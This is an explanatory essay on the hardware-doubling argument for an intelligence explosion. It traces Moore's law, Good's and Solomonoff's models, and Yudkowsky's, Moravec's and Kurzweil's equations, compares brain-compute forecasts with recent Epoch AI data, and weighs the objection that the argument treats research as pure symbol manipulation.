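# The hardware-doubling argument for an intelligence explosion, and whether it treats intelligence as formal symbol manipulation

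## The argument and the objection in brief

The hardware-doubling argument concerns what happens once computers do the work of improving computers. Computing power has doubled at a fairly steady pace for decades through the work of people, who think no faster than they used to. According to the argument, if equally able machines took over that work, each doubling would make them think faster, so the next doubling would come sooner. In theory, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a few years. That end point is one meaning of the term "singularity".

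The argument dates from the 1980s and combines two ideas from 1965, a trend in chip manufacturing and the idea of machines that design machines. Critics have challenged it on several grounds. One line of criticism disputes the view of thinking that seems to underlie the argument, rather than the hardware trend. On this view, a mind can do research entirely by itself, by rearranging symbols.

### Moore's law, strictly and loosely

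In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding transistors and resistors spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more components, but past a certain point so many chips are faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

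Moore extrapolated from only five data points, according to *1965*, an online history of the forecast by the Computer History Museum. The forecast still held up. In 1975 Moore, then at Intel, lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years. The engineer Carver Mead named the rule, and the industry came to treat it as a schedule it had to meet.

Moore's law in this original sense counts components on a chip. The hardware-doubling argument depends instead on how much computation a machine performs per second or per dollar. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, treats transistor counts as too narrow and tracks speed per unit of cost, which also reflects improvements in circuit design. From a plot of 49 calculators and computers, Kurzweil concluded that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until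 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Other authors use the name "Moore's law" for growth in computation too. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), for example, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter takes Moore's law to imply that computational resources double every year and a half.

Whether the doubling time is one year or two affects how soon the predicted endpoint arrives, but hardly changes the structure of the argument. The switch from components to computing power matters more, because a transistor count doesn't directly measure how fast a mind would run on them.

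### Good's machine that designs machines

The other idea from 1965 does not depend on a hardware trend. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

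In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplies a step missing from that argument. A machine that is better than every human at designing machines can build one more intelligent than any that humans can build. If humans built the first machine, it can therefore build one more intelligent than itself. The same is true of its successor, and if each machine uses this ability, machine intelligence keeps rising. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means a rapid rise of this kind to levels far beyond human intelligence.

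Good had explored this idea a few years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that one could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

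Good, who started the tradition that critics later objected to, expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, with organs for input and output. It would learn from experience, through positive and negative reinforcement, and be taught much like a child. He thought it quite possible that scientific imagination depends on natural language, or something like it, rather than on anything resembling formal logic.

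### Two years of work in ever fewer months

The hardware-doubling argument requires only that machines get faster, whereas Good's argument has them get better at thinking. Chalmers calls the outcome a speed explosion, meaning a rapid rise in how fast minds run, and traces the argument to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Its best-known wording is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, who published it on a web page called "Staring Into the Singularity". He announced the page on 18 November 1996 in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of transhuman technology.

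Computing speed doubles about every two years because researchers work to improve it, so the argument counts those two years as working time rather than calendar time. If programs with the abilities of human researchers did that work, and ran on the computers they were improving, speed would double, in Yudkowsky's phrase, every "two subjective years of work". Subjective time is time as counted by a mind running on a computer, so a program that runs at twice human speed does two years of thinking in one calendar year.

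At first the machine researchers run at human speed, and they take two calendar years to double computing speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The doublings after that take six months, three months, six weeks, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, and by the end of that time computing speed has passed every finite level. For the researchers, nothing has sped up, since each doubling still takes two years as they experience time. Hutter therefore wonders whether anyone on the inside could feel an explosion at all.

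An earlier, shorter version had already drawn criticism on the list. Robin Hanson replied on 17 November 1996 that computing power does not equal smartness, and that someone would have to show in more detail why it should double every two subjective years. Writing later the same day, William Kitchen thought the first point did not harm the argument, which starts from machines of roughly human intelligence and after that needs only speed. He agreed with the second point, because engineers already designed chips with simulators and layout software that ran on the latest computers, so unaided human minds had not produced the past doublings. Kitchen reasoned that if the trend already included that help, intelligent machines might lead to a shorter but constant doubling time.

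Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the literal version. Ten days after announcing the page, he set out a three-line form of the argument, with eighteen months in place of two years, in a letter he copied to the list, *Nanotechnology* (1996). There he also remarked that the arguments were "totally implausible". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, called the passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback. He wrote that it failed as a scenario because nothing justified extending the doubling time for ever, or assuming that artificial researchers would have exactly human abilities. But he thought the passage understated the case for its conclusion, because it left out any gain in the quality of thought. He later wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he worked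 on had little to do with Moore's law.

The reasoning has outlived its author's support for it. Hutter, in 2012, still presented it as the most compelling argument for a singularity.

### What "singularity" means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where something stops behaving regularly, often because a quantity becomes infinite. Hutter similarly defines it as an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. Taken at face value, the hardware-doubling argument ends in a singularity in this strict sense. Hardly anyone expects a literal one. Hutter and Chalmers think the laws of physics would stop the process short of infinity, though perhaps only at speeds and levels of intelligence far beyond those of humans.

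Most people use "singularity" more loosely, and in different senses. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who did most to establish the term, used it for a limit on prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he describes a point at which "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than ours have begun to drive events. Notes for a talk by Vinge (2005) state that nothing need become infinite. He based his forecast largely on the hardware trend, but he found speed alone less interesting. He called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock only "weakly superhuman", and he doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

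Kurzweil uses "singularity" for the part of an exponential curve where growth looks vertical to people living through it. The growth rates stay finite, and he sees no mathematical break in the curve. He also treats his curves as regular enough to forecast from. Chalmers uses the word in what he considers its core sense, an intelligence explosion through Good's feedback, whether or not speed also explodes or anything diverges.

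Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these usages into schools and argued that their strong claims contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that those machines won't change the trend, which contradicts Good's idea of feedback. They also assume that people can foresee what such machines will do, which Vinge denies.

The premise of the hardware-doubling argument is a regular trend of the kind Kurzweil relies on, but its conclusion is that the trend will break. Hutter notes that if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense implies its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect. Much therefore depends on whether each doubling would still require the same amount of *thinking* as it did under human researchers.

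### Symbols without the world

Formal symbol manipulation means changing marks by rules that depend only on the form of the marks, never on what they stand for. Long addition is an example. Imagine a clerk who has never heard of numbers but has a sheet of rules for digits, and who is given 47 written above 38. She starts on the right, where the rule for a 7 above an 8 is to write 5 and put a small stroke over the next column. The rule for a 4 above a 3 is to write 7, or 8 if there is a stroke, so she writes 8. Her answer, 85, is correct, but she has no idea that it is a quantity. She would do just as well if we replaced the ten digits with ten drawings of animals and changed the rule sheet to match.

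Suppose the 47 and the 38 are counts of sheep in two fields. The clerk can add them without looking at the fields, and if three sheep escape overnight, her answer is still 85. She also never has to wait for anything, so if she could work a million times faster, she would finish in a millionth of the time. A digital computer does the same kind of work with voltages instead of digits, which is why a faster chip adds numbers faster.

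The objection is that the hardware-doubling argument treats all research like the clerk's sums. It counts only years of thinking, and assumes they halve whenever the computer's speed doubles. But people who want to build a better chip may have to understand what their symbols stand for, and may have to make something, measure it and wait for the result before they know what to think next.

It is easy to see why critics think the argument treats intelligence as formal symbol manipulation. Vinge explained the acceleration he predicted by comparing human thought with natural selection. He argued that evolution has to try things out in the world, whereas people can "internalize the world" and run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and that machines would run the same simulations faster still. A critic will ask what keeps the simulations accurate when they replace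 trials in the world.

The worry is older than the hardware-doubling argument. An editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay added a bracketed note at the end of the essay, suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage over an artificial intelligence in some very hard fields because they could draw clues from "experiences that are not translatable into machine language". The editor's example was psychical research, which is a less convincing example today, but the point does not depend on it. Philosophers later developed the worry further. Chalmers mentions Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain is a rule-following symbolic system, and John Searle, who held that even a working emulation of a brain might have no mind.

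Even if fast minds can understand the world, they must still wait for physical processes, a separate difficulty that the argument's defenders have at least recognised. Hutter writes that machines in factories will still have to make every new generation of computers, but he expects the fast minds to design better factory machines too, so that manufacturing also accelerates. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, is more cautious. It treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops, and it predicts that AI will take over chip production last, with the longest delays, because each round requires building new factories.

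## From growing computing power to forecasts of human-level machines

The feedback loop can start only when computers do research as well as people, and forecasters have also used the hardware trend to predict when that will happen. They estimate how many operations a brain performs per second, extend the curve of falling computer prices, and find the year in which an equally powerful machine becomes affordable. The argument therefore relies on the trend twice, first to produce human-level machines and then to make them think faster. Until about twenty years ago, a single trend seemed to be enough for both.

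### What has been doubling

Shrinking transistors used to let designers both fit more of them on a chip and switch them faster without overheating it. The clock rate, which is the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose from about a million in the home computers of the late 1970s to more than three billion by 2005. It then stalled because chips could not shed the heat from faster switching, and it has not doubled since. Transistor counts kept rising, from a few hundred million per chip to around a hundred billion on the largest, and designers used the extra transistors to put more processing units on each chip.

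In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took Moore's law to mean that processor speed doubles every eighteen months. In a postscript from August 2000, he suggested applying the law instead to the amount of computing power a fixed sum of money buys, since that might soon diverge from the speed of a single processor. IBM, for example, was then working on Blue Gene, a supercomputer that would get its power from massive parallelism rather than from much faster processors.

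Growth has continued by that measure. The research group Epoch AI tracks it along with several related quantities, which grow at very different rates. The figures below come from the group's *Trends in AI* (2026), as updated on 5 November.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
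| Computing power used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

Performance per dollar is the measure closest to what Kurzweil and Bostrom had in mind. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, much faster than they are growing now. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, by the end of 2025, and the total stock had tripled during that year. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

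Training computing power grows fastest mainly because companies keep spending more. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar has risen 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of slightly more than 5-fold, so better value for money explains only a small part of the growth. The leading labs have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

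Neither source of growth can last indefinitely. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the labs have absorbed most of the supply, they could keep quadrupling their computing power every year only if total investment more than doubled every year. That would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Extrapolating the steepest of these curves therefore means assuming that an investment boom will continue, and such a boom is much less durable than the century of falling prices that Kurzweil plotted.

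### Faster minds or more of them

The prediction that computing speed will become infinite in four years assumes that each doubling halves the time a machine researcher takes for every step of its thinking. If a doubling only halves the price of computing, the same budget can run two copies of the researcher, but each thinks no faster than before.

Two researchers can't always replace one who thinks twice as fast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky (2021) points to an asymmetry that computer scientists take for granted. A processor that is a thousand times as fast can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but the slow ones can't always do the work of the fast one, because some steps depend on the result of the previous step. In research, similarly, a thousand engineers can test a thousand circuit layouts at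 once, but if the second layout depends on the result of the first, most of them will have nothing to do until the first test is over.

More chips can still speed up a single mind, up to a point, because the brain is slow and massively parallel. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that a moment of perception takes the brain no more than 100 successive steps. If a computer simulated a brain with one processor for every thousand neurons, each processor would have to update its neurons in turn. With ten times as many processors, the computer could finish each round in as little as a tenth of the time, provided that they exchanged results quickly enough. Adding processors stops helping once the work can't be divided any further. A mind at that limit might still be very fast by human standards, because a processor takes billions of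 steps a second, but speeding it up further would require higher clock rates, which have stopped growing.

Bostrom's change of definition therefore matters more to the feedback loop than it did to his forecast. In 1998 he too expected each hardware doubling to make a human-level AI think twice as fast. This follows if processors get faster, but not if the same money buys more of them. The growth of the past twenty years is better evidence for a rising population of machine researchers than for ever faster ones. How much a larger population shortens the wait for the next chip depends on how well its members can divide the work.

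Even the size of that population depends on more than operations per second, because a chip must also fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 estimate by Jason Li that accounts for both. By that estimate, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### From a retina to a date

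The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, developed the best-known version of the brain comparison. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

Ten years later, Moravec (1998) raised the estimate tenfold in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina refreshes them about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the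 retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or one billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves at a speed equivalent to about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is loose because nobody has measured that fraction.

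Moravec's forecast also depended on the price of hardware. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". In his view, humanlike machines would make economic sense when their hardware cost about $1,000, which would happen in the 2020s at the rate of progress in the late 1990s.

Bostrom took Moravec's figure as a lower limit on the brain's computing power. For an upper limit, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which comes to roughly 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower limit and sixteen short of the upper one. If speed doubled every twelve or eighteen months, supercomputers would reach the lower limit between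 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024.

Kurzweil's figure lay in between. He estimated that a machine would need 10^16 calculations per second to reproduce the function of every brain region, and 10^19 to simulate each connection in detail. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected 10^16 calculations per second to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037.

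The supercomputer forecasts held up well. Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, more than twice Moravec's estimate for the brain and early in the range of dates Bostrom had forecast. Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 was also reached within its forecast dates. An H100's rating works out at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI. Fifty H100s therefore provide 10^17, and Nvidia was selling them in quantity by early 2023.

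The price forecasts were less accurate on the whole. Epoch AI's figures imply that $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 7 × 10^13 8-bit operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.75 × 10^14 by the end of 2025. Moravec's 10^14 thus became affordable in the decade he named, and his 1988 figure became affordable years earlier than he forecast. Kurzweil's 10^16 is far behind schedule. In 2023 it took five H100s at around $30,000 each, about 150 times the price he had forecast. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy that much around 2035.

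These comparisons make the hardware look somewhat better than it is. They count only the chips, not the rest of the computer, and they use peak ratings that real programs don't reach. An 8-bit operation may also do less than one of Moravec's instructions. Inflation has the opposite effect, since $1,000 now buys roughly half what it did in 1998. Correcting for these factors could move Moravec's date by a few years, but Kurzweil's would still be wrong.

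### Does equal computing power mean equal ability?

Bostrom noted in a postscript that Blue Gene/L had overtaken the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He had never thought that hardware alone would be enough. He had guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for engineers to copy its methods. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

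Yudkowsky thinks this whole method of forecasting is unsound. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems more sensible only because we know less about how either of them uses it.

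Yudkowsky thinks the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the first of these, but the last falls as researchers learn more. The available power will eventually meet the requirement, but an estimate of the brain's operations isn't enough to predict when. Yudkowsky is confident that people could in principle build a human-level mind with less computing power than a brain uses, partly because a chip can perform a billion operations in sequence every second and a neuron can't.

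His dialogue represents Moravec's forecast less fairly. It has Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010, but Moravec expected only that a $10 million computer would be fast enough by then. In *Mind Children*, he put human equivalence about forty years away.

The forecasters had some evidence that a lack of computing power had held AI back. Bostrom quotes Moravec's explanation that the field stagnated because research budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. Researchers went from using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so for decades AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second, roughly the power of an insect's nervous system by Moravec's conversion. By 1997 researchers had a hundred times as much computing power, and their machines were reading text, recognising speech and steering cars across the country.

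More computing power also changed how the programs worked. Moravec reports that at ten million instructions per second, good text-reading programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past a hundred million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a general lesson from such cases in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an influential short essay. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first but later held the programs back, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook them. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The two general methods he singles out are search, which tries many possibilities, and learning from data.

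Deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from examples, has since tested Sutton's view on a much larger scale. The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and Epoch AI concludes that more computing power, energy and data have consistently improved performance, though better algorithms have also contributed. Yudkowsky, who had argued with Hanson about how far AI systems would generalise without special tinkering for each field, concedes part of this and admits that systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 went beyond what he had come to expect.

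Sutton's examples show that more computing power brings more ability when a method can use it, which refutes the claim that the two have little to do with each other. They don't show how much computing power is needed to match a human researcher, so they don't refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim.

A later forecast illustrates both halves of that conclusion. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing power needed to *train* a human-level system, whereas Moravec had considered only the power needed to run one. Her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A retrospective on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would advance through sheer scale. It also says that a date in the 2050s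 is no longer plausible and that most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra now looks too pessimistic about what people would manage to do with the hardware, though Kurzweil had been too optimistic about its price.

The brain comparison can be criticized for reducing thought to a number of operations, but not everyone who made it pictured a mind cut off from the world. Moravec took his conversion factor from robots that had to see. Bostrom wrote that a brain-like network would need rich sensory input, and suggested cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs. He considered this the easy part, which the technology of 1998 could already supply. A critic should question the assumption that experience is easy to supply and that the rest can follow soon after the computing power exists.

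### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Even if more computing power always brings more ability, each doubling might bring less than the one before. The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in 2018, on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, that this may well be true of designing machines. His main example was a graph of computer chess since the 1980s. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 100-point lead can expect to win 64% of the time. Over that period, computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace, but the programs' ratings rose in a straight line.

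Felten then asked what would follow if machine design were like chess, and a machine's intelligence improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine a thousand times as intelligent as another would improve itself only a little faster, and after a time *T* intelligence would have grown roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly. Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines designed better machines. Felten didn't claim to know that Good was wrong, but he found diminishing returns very plausible and thought that believers in a singularity had to explain why machine design wouldn't have them.

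However, the line is straight in large part because the Elo scale is logarithmic. If a draw counts as half a win, a lead of *D* points corresponds to odds of 10^(*D*/400) to 1. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.78 to 1, which is Felten's 64%. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth.

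The same ambiguity affects measurements of today's AI. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and the top score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year. The inputs multiplied over the same period, so the pattern resembles Felten's graph. But nobody can tell from the points alone whether this year's 14-point gain was a larger or smaller improvement than last year's.

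The right measure for the feedback loop is how much sooner a better machine finishes designing the next one, not points or odds. The hardware-doubling argument has an advantage over Good's here because it measures output in operations per second, and doubling that number means the same thing to everyone. Felten's doubt still applies in another form, because each doubling may take more work than the last. Bostrom had already noted in 1998 that a new chip took about 400 engineers and that the number had been growing.

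## How steady doubling becomes an explosion

To see how much diminishing returns would matter, it helps to write the loop out as a sum. In the 1996 series that Hutter quotes from Yudkowsky, the total calendar time in years is

*T* = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

Halving every term of *T* = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is the same series without the 2 at the front. So *T*/2 = *T* − 2, and *T* = 4. The total is always twice the first interval, so if the first doubling takes eighteen months, the total is three years.

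The argument depends little on the infinity at the end. Ten doublings take all but a day and a half of the four years and make the researchers about a thousand times as fast. They would still reach that speed if the laws of physics prevented any further doublings.

Now suppose that each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the last, because the easy improvements come first. The researchers are twice as fast by then, so each interval is *k*/2 times as long as the previous one. If *k* is 1.5, the intervals are 24 months, 18 months, 13.5 months and so on, and they add up to eight years. If *k* is 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every doubling takes two years, as in ordinary Moore's law. If *k* is greater than 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

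The explosion therefore still happens unless the problems get harder at least as fast as the machines get faster. Economists usually express this through research returns, or *r*, the number of times performance doubles each time research effort doubles. When *k* is 2, *r* is 1, and a smaller *k* means a larger *r*. A closed loop accelerates whenever *r* is above 1.

### A community that buys its own members

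Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reached an infinity without making anyone think faster. In his model, machine researchers get cheaper, so a steady budget buys more of them every year, and they join the effort to make computers cheaper still. Chalmers calls this growth in numbers a "population explosion", and the equations describe nothing else. They use five symbols:

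- *t* is the time in years.
- *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. It equals 1 at the start.
- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. It also equals 1 at the start.
- *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
- *A* is a constant that sets how fast a community of a given size improves computers.

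The clock starts when machines approach human ability, as Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out. From then on, the community grows by whatever the budget buys, and the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community:

*dc/dt* = *Rx*

*d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *Ac*

Solomonoff assumed that the original human community doubled *x* every four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates time and leaves *Ac dc* = *R dx*. Integrating from the starting values gives *Rx* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*, and since *Rx* is the growth of the community,

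*dc/dt* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The square produces the explosion because, once the community is large, doubling its size roughly quadruples the number of members it gains each year. The community's size therefore becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive *R*. Solomonoff puts that time at 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. Exact integration gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so his figures are slightly high. Cutting the budget to a hundredth, from *R* = 1 to *R* = 0.01, delays the explosion by only about 17 years.

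He considered *R* = 0.1 a reasonable case. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, and that 10,000 such machines would match the world's computer scientists. They would have cost $100 billion then, but $100 million forty years later if prices kept halving every four years. A budget of $10 million a year from 2025 would lead to the infinity in about 2036. Growth would seem slow for most of that time. The equation implies that the community would take 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It would reach a hundred times its original size after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the infinity.

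Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He was least confident in the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each kept the trend going, and he could see several more technologies coming, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

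Solomonoff's model also assumes that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast. In an afterthought to the essay, he argued that this assumption was too cautious, though it may seem optimistic to anyone who has worked on a large project. Human scientists exchange ideas through speech, which carries very little information. The parts of one large machine could share all their information, so he expected a machine *n* times as large to be much more than *n* times as productive.

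### Using chips and running on them

William Kitchen objected in 1996 that computers had already helped produce the past doublings. Yudkowsky (2008) tried to show in *Sustained Strong Recursion* why using computers has such a different effect from running on them.

Yudkowsky drew a comparison with saving. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year now earns $100,500, and the total still grows in a straight line. To get exponential growth, the saver has to reinvest the interest, then the interest on that, and so on. Yudkowsky thought a chip engineer's computer was like the single bond. He guessed that the next doubling might take nineteen months instead of eighteen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and seventeen if they received sealed computers from 2018. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel. One commenter objected that nobody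 could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would buy more of the old machines and connect them.

He then imagines that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. With human engineers, computing speed *s* grows as *e^t*, where *t* is calendar time in suitable units. If progress really depends on how long the engineers have worked, *s* should grow as *e^y*, where *y* is the subjective time that has passed for them. For people the two kinds of time are the same, so history can't distinguish between the two formulas. For engineers who run on chips, *s* is also the rate at which subjective time passes, so

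*dy/dt* = *e^y*, and therefore *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

Here *C* is the date at which *y* becomes infinite. The speed is 1/(*C* − *t*), so it doubles each time the remaining time halves, as in the 1996 series. If speed initially doubles every two years, it becomes infinite after about 2.9 years rather than four, because the engineers benefit from each small improvement as soon as it is made instead of waiting for a full doubling.

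Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would make research 64 times as fast, whereas the same chips would hardly speed up Intel's human engineers. If chip technology would have stagnated for ten years in human hands, engineers running 64 times as fast would still need ten years of work to get past the obstacle, but they would finish in about eight weeks of calendar time.

Yudkowsky does not offer this as a forecast. He calls Moore's law a "red herring" and doesn't think AI depends on its continuing. In his model, the engineers also have robot hands and senses that speed up along with their minds. In the comments, Hanson objected that factors can promote one another's growth without making growth accelerate, and that the model left out what even the simplest economic models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most such feedback loops would not explode.

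Moravec (1999) had already derived the equation, in other symbols, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He used *W* for world knowledge and *V* for computer speed, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that *V* = *e^W*. For example, a better sorting method might halve the work, and a better circuit might halve it again. If computers produce all new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then *dW/dt* = *V*, and *V* becomes infinite.

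Moravec thought it more realistic to assume that people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so that *dW/dt* = 1 + *V*. The curve looks like ordinary Moore's law for a long time. When the machines contribute as much as the people, speed is growing at only twice its old rate, but it becomes infinite within one more of the old doubling times. In this model, people would see a long record of steady growth whether or not an explosion was coming.

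He suspected that *V* = *e^W* was too generous, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker versions. The infinity remained when speed grew as the square of knowledge, but vanished when speed was proportional to knowledge. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) considers a quantity that grows at a rate equal to some power of itself. An exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. An exponent of (*n* + 1)/*n*, which is always above 1, gives an infinity at time *n*. An exponent only slightly above 1 therefore still leads to an infinity, though it may be very far off.

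### Kurzweil's curves without an infinity

Kurzweil also has computers contribute to research, yet his curves never become infinite. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys and *W* is knowledge about building computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

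*dW/dt* = *c*₂*V*

Together these give *dW/dt* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is ordinary exponential growth. The result differs from Moravec's because Kurzweil's first equation has each additional discovery add a fixed amount to computing speed, whereas Moravec has it multiply the speed. Kurzweil says innovations generally multiply one another's effects, but he defends his equation as a conservative simplification.

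To explain why doubling times had shortened over the twentieth century, he adds the resources spent on computing, *N*, which grow exponentially on their own. Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, which produces double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the quantity remains finite at every date.

Kurzweil notes that if knowledge grew at a rate proportional to any power of itself above 1, it would become infinite at a definite time. He rejects such formulas because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are finite, and because he thinks the historical data fit a double exponential.

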